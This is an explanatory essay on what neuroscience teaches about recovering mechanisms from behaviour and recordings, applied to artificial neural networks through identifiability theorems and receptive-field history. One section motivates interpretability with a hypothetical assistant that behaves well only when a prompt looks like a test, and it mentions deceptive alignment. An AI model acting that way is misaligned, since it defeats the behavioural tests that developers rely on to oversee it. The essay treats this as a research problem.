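# What neuroscience teaches about recovering internal mechanisms from behavior and recordings

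## What it means to recover a mechanism

A nervous system turns sensory input into behavior. Neuroscientists have to infer how it does so from what an animal does, electrical recordings from its cells, the effects of damage, and maps of which cells connect to which. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) traces this effort to Edgar Adrian's recordings of nerve signals in the 1920s and to the first recordings from single nerve cells about ten years later.

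Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, pose a similar problem for a different reason. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that work on image-recognition networks has followed much the same path as the neuroscience of vision, including its early mistakes.

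Researchers in both fields are looking for mechanisms. A mechanism consists of the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce the system's behavior.

### Three things one can know about a calculator

Someone who types 37 + 25 into a pocket calculator, sees 62, and tries a few more sums will soon predict the display every time. That person has an input-output description, which specifies the output that follows each input but not what happens in between. They can work it out from school arithmetic without opening the case.

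An engineer with fine enough probes could record the voltage on every wire in a calculator while someone presses the keys. Given enough recordings, a statistical model could predict those voltages for sums it wasn't fitted to, which is much harder than predicting the display. But the engineer could predict the voltages correctly and still not know what a given wire is for.

To explain how the calculator computes, one has to describe its parts and what they do, roughly as follows. One group of transistors holds the digits of the first number, and another holds the digits of the second. An adder combines the two rightmost digits and, when their sum exceeds nine, sends a carry to the next column. For 37 + 25, the adder makes 12 out of 7 and 5, keeps the 2, and carries a 1 into 3 + 2. Anyone who knows this can also predict the effect of a fault. If the carry wire were cut, the display would show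 52 instead of 62.

A different process could produce the same display. Marr points out that an engineer can build a machine that calculates in decimal throughout, or one that converts its inputs to binary, calculates in binary, and converts the result back. Pocket calculators of his day mostly used decimal, and general-purpose computers mostly used binary. In binary, 37 is 100101 and 25 is 11001; they add up to 111110, which is 62 again. As long as the numbers fit in both machines, nobody can tell the machines apart by their answers to whole-number sums. Sums of fractions might reveal the difference, because one tenth has no finite expansion in binary. A machine that stores fractions in binary therefore holds only an approximation to 0.1, and adding it enough times can make the error large enough to show on the display.

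### Marr's three levels

Marr used the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information.

The computational level concerns what problem a machine solves and why it solves that one. A cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions that together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately should not change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price.

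The algorithmic level consists of a way of writing the numbers (decimal, binary, Roman) and a procedure for combining them. These choices depend on each other, since a procedure that works well on decimal digits works badly on Roman numerals. The implementation level is the physical device. A child who adds with a pencil from right to left and carries may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, on very different hardware. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

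"Mechanism" here means the algorithmic level, plus enough of the implementation to say which physical part carries out which step, but not what the parts are made of. Marr used the word more narrowly in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), where "mechanisms" such as adders and memories were one of four levels, between algorithm and hardware.

The scheme is harder to apply to neural networks than to cash registers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that algorithm and implementation are hard to distinguish in such networks, because they have no program separate from their connections. The choice of level can also determine whether two networks count as having the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2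 on a twelve-hour dial. Earlier analyses disagreed about whether separately trained networks reach the same solution. The paper argues that their circuits differ but share one solution at a more abstract level, and that much of the disagreement came from comparing networks without specifying the level.

### Neurons and spikes, units and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (Coward, 2024) puts the number in the human brain at about 86 billion. Each receives input from some ten thousand others on average, through junctions called synapses. Most of the signals that neuroscientists record are spikes, which are pulses in the voltage across the cell's membrane that last about a thousandth of a second. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold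 the cell fires. The spike runs along the cell's output fiber to its synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next cells more or less likely to fire. One spike from a cell looks much like another, so neuroscientists usually count spikes or note when they occur, and ignore their shape. This account is simplified, because the chemicals also spread outside the synapses and a neuron's input branches may do some computing of their own, as Jonas and Kording (2017) note in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which tried neuroscience's methods on a chip.

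An artificial network consists of units, which borrow from neurons the idea of adding up many inputs and little else. Each connection into a unit has a weight, a number that says how strongly the input counts and in which direction. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

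Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The activation is the value the unit takes on a given input. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1, a constant of zero, and a function f that replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2, and inputs of 1 and 4 give 0. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in under a hundred lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights.

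### Four kinds of evidence, in order of access

Investigators can get at a system to different depths, and what they can observe depends on how far in they get.

| Evidence | What it observes in a nervous system | What it observes in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Which response follows which stimulus | Which output follows which input |
| Passive recording | The spikes of some cells, or the average activity of a region, during a task | The activation of any unit, or of all of them, on a given input |
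| Intervention | What changes after an experimenter silences, stimulates or destroys a part | What changes after a researcher overwrites an activation or edits a weight |
| Wiring | Which cells connect to which, usually without what each connection does | Every weight, and so every connection and its strength |

A member of the public who types questions to a chatbot can observe only its behavior, the top row of the table. The company that holds the weights has access to everything in the table at once, which no neuroscientist has ever had for a human brain.

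Behavior can sometimes provide evidence about which algorithm a system uses, beyond its input-output description, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first proposal for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because of such evidence, mostly from experiments on human perception. How much such evidence can reveal about a mechanism, even in principle, is a mathematical question about identifiability. A mechanism is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, ignoring differences that do not matter.

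Recordings can show that a system contains information without showing that the system uses it, a distinction Hu and colleagues stress. On an old calculator with a glowing display, an 8 lights seven segments and a 1 lights two, so the current drawn from the battery varies with the digit shown. An engineer could learn to guess the digit from the current, although no part of the calculator measures the current in order to add. Marr thought that recording from single elements of a conventional computer was unlikely to reveal what any of them was doing, and that physiologists had been lucky that brains seemed easier to study this way.

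Interventions show that a part matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Removing a calculator's battery stops it from adding, even though the battery does no arithmetic. A complete wiring diagram limits which parts can directly influence which others, but someone still has to work out what the arrangement computes.

### Why AI alignment has a stake in this

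AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Developers mostly check it by testing behavior, so the problem of the two calculators matters in practice. Imagine two AI assistants that refuse to help with fraud on every one of a thousand test prompts. One refuses because the request is for fraud, and the other because the prompt looks like a test. They get identical scores, and their behavior differs only when someone requests help with fraud in a prompt that doesn't look like a test, which may not happen until after release.

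Barez and colleagues write that two standard safety measures are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its developers want while pursuing some other goal. The two measures are training on human ratings of a model's answers and red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behavior.

Even when no deceit is involved, a model can predict accurately without having learned the rule that generated its data. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe models that other researchers trained on simulated orbits. Newton's laws, which are about as simple as such rules get, generated all the training data, and the models became very accurate at predicting trajectories. But they failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had learned some other regularity that happened to agree with Newton's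 laws on the orbits.

In principle, knowing the mechanism would show which of the two assistants one has. It is less clear whether present methods can do this. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioral tests miss. They also list false confidence from a partial or mistaken account among the risks of the whole approach.

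### Rival standards for success

Researchers disagree about when they may say that they understand a system, and they have at least four standards to choose from.

Prediction is the easiest to score, but a model can predict well and still get the mechanism wrong. The best-known example is Ptolemy's epicycles, which forecast the positions of the planets well from a false theory. Serre and Pavlick add a recent case, Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It outperforms classical cognitive models on participants it was not trained on. Critics then found that in some cases it stays accurate without any information about the task by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which is not how people decide. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) calls for models of the brain that not only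 fit the data but also expose assumptions and causal structure that a researcher can reason with.

A biologist who studied cell death proposed repair. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his colleagues at work on a broken transistor radio. They buy a crate of working ones, sort the components by shape and color, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds the antenna and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a part that some radios need instead, and a feud follows until somebody discovers the switch between the two. With the full catalog in hand they can replace a component that is visibly burnt. They are stuck if the trouble is several components out of tune, since those look perfectly normal. A trained repairman with a circuit diagram would manage. (Lazebnik had lost the diagram for his own radio, which he gave as part of the reason it was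 still broken.)

Replacement is a stricter test of understanding than repair. By this standard, we understand a brain region when we can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that a synthetic part could take over. Jonas and Kording report that some engineers are pursuing this for sensory and memory systems. Replacement is a demanding test of what the region contributes to the whole, but it doesn't show how the region works inside, because a substitute with the same inputs and outputs would pass even if it worked quite differently.

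Control means being able to make a system do what one wants. Researchers can already steer language models to some extent by adding a chosen set of numbers to their activations. In Serre and Pavlick's example, one addition makes a model answer "good" with "bad", and another makes it answer with "bueno". These additions keep working across contexts, so they act on something real in the model. But people can control a system without understanding it, just as someone can turn a volume knob for years without learning how an amplifier works, and they may not know what to do when the usual control stops working.

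The description must also be one that a person can follow. Anyone with an artificial network's weights can write out every multiplication and addition that led from an input to its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but is usually a poor explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score an explanation on its faithfulness to the model and its complexity. The full trace does perfectly on faithfulness and terribly on complexity, whereas a simple but wrong explanation does well only on complexity.

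Lillicrap and Kording worry that a capable system may have no description that is both short and good enough to do what the system does. They compare two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules that plays Go well, and the networks that do play it well seem to need to be large. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a capable system comes from the world, which is full of particulars that don't follow from any compact principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them. They conclude that neuroscientists would do better to study how brains develop and learn, because the rules for those processes may be short.

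Coward is more hopeful because engineers understand the largest computing systems, which have on the order of 10¹⁵ transistors, even though no engineer can think about all the transistors at once. Engineers use several levels of description, each less detailed than the one below, and know how to translate between neighboring levels. But they designed those systems in modules so that they could be described this way, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will have the same structure. Coward argues that natural selection pushed brains toward modules too.

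Lillicrap and Kording's argument applies most strongly to attempts to describe a whole network. An investigator may have a much narrower question, such as whether an assistant's refusals depend on signs that it is being tested. That question could have a short answer even if there is no short description of what the network knows about balloons.

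## What inputs and outputs can determine in principle

Since the 1950s, mathematicians have asked how much of a system's mechanism could be determined from unlimited data on its inputs and outputs alone. They have proved that for some families of systems no amount of such data is enough, and that for others the outputs reveal almost every internal connection.

### Two circuits for one function

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end can work this way, and light when exactly one switch is up. An engineer can build the function from simpler logic gates as a "not both" circuit, (a or b) and not (a and b), or as a "one alone" circuit, (a and not b) or (b and not a). In each circuit, a final gate combines the signals on two intermediate wires.

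| a | b | "Not both" wires: a or b | a and b | "One alone" wires: a and not b | b and not a | Output of both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits give the same output for all four possible input combinations, but a single internal measurement can tell them apart. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate wires are on in the "not both" circuit and off in the "one alone" circuit, so probing either wire is enough. When both inputs are 0, every intermediate wire is off in both circuits, so a probe can't distinguish them. When only one input is 1, each circuit has one intermediate wire on and one off, so a probe can't distinguish them unless the wire is labeled.

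*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) formally defines identifiability for artificial networks. If θ is all of a network's weights and constants, and f_θ is the function it computes, then θ is identifiable if every η with f_η = f_θ differs from θ only in trivial ways, such as listing the same units in another order. Whether θ is identifiable therefore depends on which networks η may come from. If the box may contain any arrangement of gates, infinitely many circuits fit, because two inverters in a row can be added to any wire without changing the output. An investigator who already knows that the box contains a "not both" circuit has nothing left to identify.

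### Boxes with memory

An exclusive-or circuit's output depends only on its current inputs, not on earlier ones. In "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956), Edward Moore studied black boxes with a finite number of internal states that change as inputs arrive. He proved that there is a machine in which every two states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

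A box with a lamp and two buttons shows how this can happen.

| State | Lamp | Left button leads to | Right button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the box is in A, B or C. Pressing the left button lights the lamp if the box was in A or C and leaves it dark if the box was in B. But A and C both lead to D, so no later test can show which of the two it was. Pressing the right button lights the lamp if the box was in C, but it sends both A and B to C, so those two can no longer be told apart. Each press answers one question about the starting state but destroys the evidence needed to answer another. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland's computer science department, compares Moore's result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, with the two questions corresponding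 to an electron's position and velocity.

With a second box in the same state, the investigator could solve the problem by pressing left on one and right on the other. Researchers can copy an artificial network and restart it as often as they like, but neuroscientists can't return an animal's brain to exactly the state it was in a minute ago.

This investigator at least had the table of states. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, when the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can work out every machine of this kind, even if the starting state is fixed, although a large part of them can be worked out. A box that has behaved simply for a million presses may be simple, or it may contain a counter that changes its behavior on press 1,000,001. If the investigator knows a limit on the number of states, only finitely many different behaviors are possible.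 Any two of them differ on some finite series of presses, so a long enough set of trials, each from a fresh start, will identify the right one.

### Changing the internal coordinates

The most extreme ambiguity occurs in a kind of model that engineers use constantly. A linear state-space model has a list of internal numbers x, which change at each time step according to their own present values and the input u, and an output y that is a weighted sum of them:

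x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

A, B and C are tables of weights (matrices). Now take any matrix T that has an inverse, and describe the inside of the system by z = Tx instead of x. Substituting gives:

z(t+1) = (TAT⁻¹)z(t) + (TB)u(t)

y(t) = (CT⁻¹)z(t)

These equations have different weights but produce exactly the same outputs for every input, because T and T⁻¹ cancel. There are infinitely many choices of T.

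For example, picture two leaky stores. At each step one keeps half of its contents and the other a quarter, each receives the input u, and the output is their total. After a single input of 1, the output runs 2, 0.75, 0.3125, and so on. Now build another system whose internal variables are s, the sum of the two stores, and d, their difference:

s(t+1) = 0.375s(t) + 0.125d(t) + 2u(t)

d(t+1) = 0.125s(t) + 0.375d(t)

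Its output, s, also runs 2, 0.75, 0.3125. A wiring diagram would show no connection between the stores, but it would show s and d each feeding the other. No amount of input and output data can therefore show whether the two parts of the system interact. The two decay rates, 0.5 and 0.25, can be recovered from the outputs because they are the same for every choice of T.

### A feed-forward twin for every recurrent network

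He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* that any recurrent network of noisy on-off units can be converted into a feed-forward network with the same input-output behavior at a chosen delay. A recurrent network has connections that form loops, so activity can circulate, while signals in a feed-forward network only travel onward. The conversion makes a copy of all the units for each time step, stacks the copies as layers, and connects each layer to the next in the way that the original units at one step influence the units at the next. If the original network has n units and the delay is T steps, the feed-forward network has n(T + 1) units. For example, a network of 100 units observed after 50 steps needs a feed-forward network of 5,100 units.

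Sometimes a much smaller system can have the same input-output behavior. In one example, a recurrent network has four units, each of which receives input from the other three and should fire when an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later. Over those steps, the starting state of each other unit affects the output twice, so its effects cancel, while the input affects it three times, so one effect remains. The output therefore matches the input with probability 0.578.

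The feed-forward system is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. After two copies, the output matches the input if both copies were right or both were wrong, so the probability of a match is 0.697² + 0.303², which is also 0.578. Someone who sets the input and reads the output two steps later can't tell the chain from the loop.

Whether a network has a loop matters to some theories of consciousness. One contested theory identifies consciousness with integrated information (φ). Roughly, φ measures how much less a system would constrain its own past and next states if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. In this example, φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

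The match holds only at the chosen delay. One step after the input, the two systems' output probabilities differ by as much as 0.477, and after three steps by 0.074. An internal recording also distinguishes them. He and colleagues calculate that, with a sensor that errs one time in ten, readings from one interior unit favor the right system by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and readings from all four units do so after about four trials.

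### How much evidence an experiment can give

He and colleagues use a single number, D\*, to express whether an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism and how many trials that will take. Suppose the true mechanism is θ and the claim is that its φ is above some value. The claim is false of certain other mechanisms, θ′, and the investigator has to rule all of them out. The investigator can choose among several kinds of trial, labeled a, and spends a share w_a of the trials on each. Then:

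D\* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

P_θ^a is the probability of each possible result of trial a if θ is the true mechanism. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly one such result favors θ over θ′ on average, on a logarithmic scale. The minimum is for the rival that is hardest to exclude (or a limit, if rivals come ever closer to θ). The maximum means the investigator divides the trials as well as possible.

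If D\* is zero, some rival produces the same results as θ in every trial on the menu, or rivals come arbitrarily close to doing so. An investigator who wants to make a false claim at most 5 percent of the time must assert the claim no more often than that when the rival is the true mechanism. Since the data are the same under θ, the investigator will also assert the claim at most 5 percent of the time when it is true, however large the sample.

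If D\* is above zero, any method that is sure to reach the true claim eventually, and has a false-claim rate of at most α, needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D\* trials. Suppose the exclusive-or circuit being tested is "not both", and the investigator wants to exclude "one alone" with α = 0.05. The probe reads one wire per trial and errs one time in ten. With both inputs at 1, it shows "on" with probability 0.9 for one circuit and 0.1 for the other, so D\* is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76. The minimum average is therefore log 20/1.76, or about 1.7 trials. If the probe errs 45 percent of the time, D\* falls to 0.02 and the minimum rises to about 150. If the investigator can read only the output, D\* is zero.

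A particular method may need more trials than this lower limit. He and colleagues prove that a suitable method approaches the limit as α becomes very small, but in one set of simulations, at an α of 0.05, their own method needed 8 to 14 times as many trials as the limit.

D\* depends on both the claim and the available trials, so it can be positive for one claim about a system and zero for another. With some noise added to its output, the linear system above would have a positive D\* for a claim about its rates of decay and a D\* of zero for the claim that its parts interact. A claim can also take many trials to establish even when it is true by a wide margin. He and colleagues describe networks in which φ jumps as the probabilities change. Close to such a jump, halving the distance to it makes the proof take about four times as many trials, even though φ stays well above the value in the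 claim.

Recording some of the units doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In the four-unit network, when one unit is unrecorded, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can give identical one-step data. In a five-unit version with two hidden units, recordings of any length depend on the hidden units only through the product of two numbers that measure their reliability. A pair with values 0.8 and 0.4 can't be distinguished in the recordings from a pair with 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. One intervention on a hidden unit is enough to distinguish them. However, these are toy networks with known equations, which an investigator of a brain doesn't have.

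### When the outputs determine the network

Inputs and outputs constrain the internals of many artificial networks much more tightly than those of a linear system. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether the function that a feed-forward network computes determines its layout, weights and constants. They report that earlier work suggests it does, apart from certain symmetries, if the network meets certain "genericity conditions", which exclude special coincidences among the weights.

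The symmetries come from the function that each unit applies to its total input. A common choice in the early literature was tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, 3·tanh(2x + 1) equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1) for every x. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that these are the only ambiguities for tanh networks with a single layer of units between input and output, as long as the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller one computes the same function.

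In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks that start from rest. They contrast it with the linear case, where any invertible T leaves the outputs unchanged. Each unit in their networks applies a curved function to its own total input, so a change of coordinates preserves the outputs only if applying it before the function gives the same result as applying it after. Sums and differences of units fail this test, since tanh(p + q) is not tanh(p) + tanh(q). Only reorderings and sign reversals pass, so a network of n units has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent descriptions (eight for two units), while the linear system has infinitely many. Albertini and Sontag had already proved the same for continuous-time networks in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), which also shows that the outputs largely determine the curved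 function itself.

Charles Fefferman extended the result to feed-forward tanh networks with any number of layers. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, describes an unknown network whose internals are hidden. Its output for every input would, in principle, be enough to determine the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to reordering and sign.

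Their proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at certain inputs. For a unit in the first layer, these points are evenly spaced along a line, at intervals that depend on the unit's weight. The points for each later layer cluster around those of the layer before, so counting the levels of clustering gives the number of layers. This method requires knowing the function exactly, because extending it this way can magnify even the smallest error without limit. Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

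The theorem also requires that no weight is zero, that the constants within a layer differ in size, and that the ratios of certain weights avoid some simple fractions. Some conditions like these are unavoidable. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and constants, they always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. A pair with outgoing weights of 1 and 4 therefore can't be distinguished from a pair with 2 and 3.

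### Reading a network from its bends

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into a working procedure for another kind of network, whose units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a black box contains f(x) = 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x − 3).

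| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Rolnick and Körding's procedure compares the slopes between neighboring points and adds new points wherever the slopes differ, which narrows down where each bend is. Here it would find bends at 1 and 3, with slopes of 0, 2 and 1 on the three pieces. So one unit switches at 1 and adds 2 to the slope, and another switches at 3 and subtracts 1.

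The data don't determine how the 2 splits between the weight going into a unit and the weight coming out. The network could contain 2·relu(x − 1) or 0.5·relu(4x − 4), which are equal for every x. A bend also doesn't show which side the unit is active on, because relu(x − 1) and relu(1 − x) both bend at 1 and raise the slope by 1 there. If the box contains only two units, the flat piece on the left shows that both are inactive there, because otherwise f would have a slope of −2, 1 or −1.

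If the number of units is unlimited, the ambiguity returns. For example, 2·relu(x − 1) equals 2·relu(1 − x) + 2·relu(x) − 2·relu(−x) − 2 for every x. In the second expression, the units relu(x) and relu(−x) both switch at 0, but their bends cancel, so no query can reveal them.

In a network with many inputs, a first-layer unit switches on or off along a flat surface through the space of inputs. A deeper unit's surface bends exactly where it crosses the surface of an earlier unit, because one of the deeper unit's inputs turns on or off there. The sharpness of the bend depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding prove that one can recover the network from these surfaces layer by layer, up to reordering and rescaling, if the surfaces of connected units cross and the network isn't one of a vanishingly small set of exceptions. If the surfaces of two connected units never cross,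 the weight between them may be impossible to determine. For example, if a unit is active only when a unit that feeds it is silent, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output.

In Rolnick and Körding's experiments, the procedure recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers to very high accuracy. Some networks had been trained to recognize handwritten digits, and others to memorize 1,000 arbitrary points. The procedure also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, except for a small fraction of the weights in some cases. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with ten units in every layer except the one under study. They also write that a designer could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

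Grillo and Montúfar later proved that identifiable settings of the weights exist for every relu layout with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Any small enough change to one of these settings gives another identifiable setting. The number of quantities that the outputs can determine is the number of weights and constants minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit can be rescaled freely. The same subtraction works for the two-unit example, although its single input puts it outside the theorem. Its seven weights and constants minus its two hidden units leave five quantities: the positions of two bends, two changes of slope, and the overall height of the graph. Minimality was enough to make Sussmann's networks identifiable, but Grillo and Montúfar also construct relu networks from which no unit can be removed and whose weights can still vary continuously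 without changing the function.

### What separates the two sets of results

Albertini and Sontag's theorem that outputs determine a recurrent network's weights is compatible with every recurrent network having a feed-forward twin. Albertini and Sontag compare only noiseless networks that obey the same form of equation, and they assume that the investigator sees the outputs for input sequences of every length. The twin has a different architecture and matches the original at one delay.

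The choice of inputs can make as much difference as the choice of family. Two simple relu networks compute exclusive-or. The network relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) corresponds to the "one alone" circuit, and relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) resembles the "not both" circuit. They agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1. If the inputs may take values in between, the single query a = b = ½ distinguishes them without any internal measurement, because the "one alone" network gives 0 and the other gives 1.

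The recovery results depend on four assumptions, and neither brains nor the language models behind chatbots meet them all.

| Assumption | A brain | A language model behind a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| The family of networks is known | Only roughly | Often in outline, but the theorems above cover simpler families |
| Outputs are precise and free of noise | No | Usually not, since the user sees words and not the numbers behind them |
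| The investigator may choose any input | Within limits, and without a reset | Any text and a fresh start each time, but nothing between two words |
| No part is redundant | No | Unlikely |

Rolnick and Körding note that relu applied to a weighted sum of inputs seems to describe many biological neurons well. But to know the family of equations that describes a brain, we would also need equations for the neurons that relu fits badly and for the changes that occur as the brain learns. An animal's response to the same stimulus also varies from one presentation to the next, which makes the bends in a function hard to find.

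Most current language models are transformers, which combine information from different words in ways that plain relu layers don't. Grillo and Montúfar report that mathematicians have only begun to classify the changes that leave a transformer's function the same. A more basic problem is that text is discrete. Rolnick and Körding's search moves a little way along a line and checks whether the slope has changed, but a chat user can't enter a prompt a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The user's position is closer to that of someone who can enter only 0s and 1s into the exclusive-or networks.

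If these assumptions aren't met, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but it may still be possible. Even if the full mechanism can't be recovered, some of its properties may be, as the decay rates were in the linear system.

### Recovered weights are not yet an explanation

Someone who recovered relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) from a black box, with every weight correct, would still have to work out what it does. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first unit counts how many inputs are on, and the second is active only when both are. The network therefore computes the count and subtracts 2 if both inputs are on. Whether this is the "not both" circuit depends on whether one accepts a unit that outputs 0, 1 or 2 as a version of "a or b", which the weights don't determine.

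The size of a recovered weight can also be misleading. Units can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so 2·relu(x − 1) might appear in the recovered network as 0.001·relu(2000x − 2000). An investigator who assumed that large weights mark important connections would draw the wrong conclusion, even from a perfect recovery.

These puzzles are minor with two units, but Lillicrap and Kording argued that a network with millions of weights may have no short description. Maxime Méloux and colleagues have argued that several explanations may fit even a complete set of weights. A study by He and colleagues found that equally accurate language models can rely on different internal parts. A company that trains a language model already has the weights that a perfect recovery would produce, but it still has to find out how the model works.

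## Mapping what single cells respond to

A probe on one wire was enough to tell the two exclusive-or circuits apart. For much of the twentieth century, physiologists had roughly that access to the brain. They could place an electrode on one cell at a time and look for stimuli that changed its firing. The part or pattern of the stimulus that changes a cell's firing is called the cell's receptive field.

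### One fiber at a time

In 1931 Keffer Hartline and C. H. Graham set out to record from single fibers of an optic nerve. Hartline (1967), in his Nobel lecture *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, calls the horseshoe crab a fortunate choice because its long optic nerves can be frayed into thin bundles and split until only one active fiber remains. Brighter light made that fiber fire faster, although a very wide range of brightness produced only a modest range of firing rates.

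Hartline then studied the frog, whose optic nerve fibers spread out in a thin layer over the retina, where he could reach them. Some fibers fired for as long as the light was on. Others fired when the light came on and again when it went off, and a third group fired only when it dimmed. Each fiber responded to light within an area of about one square millimeter on the retina, which Hartline called its receptive field.

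Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge patterns and functional organization of mammalian retina*, mapped receptive fields in the cat. He rested an electrode on a ganglion cell, one of the cells whose fibers form the optic nerve, and moved a spot of light 0.2 millimeters wide around it. In one cell, a spot near the electrode produced spikes while it was on, but the same spot half a millimeter away produced spikes only after it went off. Most cells had a center and a surround that responded in opposite ways, with some centers responding when the light came on and others when it went off. Against a brighter background, the field shrank and the response from the surround tended to disappear.

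In the horseshoe crab, Hartline got from responses to a mechanism. He noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed the receptor he was recording from, and suspected its neighbors. In one experiment, two receptor units lit separately fired 53 and 46 times in a second and a half. Lit together, they fired 43 and 35 times. Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff found that a simple set of equations described any number of units:

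r_p = e_p − Σ_j K_pj (r_j − r⁰_pj)

Here r_p is the firing rate of unit p, and e_p is the rate it would have if lit alone. K_pj is the strength with which unit j inhibits p, and r⁰_pj is the rate that j must exceed before it inhibits p. This is consistent with the anatomy, since bundles of nerve fibers run sideways between the units, and cutting them abolished the inhibition.

The equations also explain why people looking at the boundary between a bright area and a dim one see a light band and a dark band that aren't in the image. Units just inside the bright area have some dimly lit neighbors, so they receive less inhibition than units further in and fire more. Units just inside the dim area receive extra inhibition and fire less. When Ratliff and Hartline moved such a boundary across the crab's eye, one unit's firing peaked just inside the bright area and dipped just inside the dim area.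 When they masked all the other units, its firing followed the actual light.

### Bars and edges in the cat's cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel first tried Kuffler's spots on cells in the cat's visual cortex and got no response. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that in 1958, after several hours on a single cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words. The cell was responding to a faint moving line that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot.

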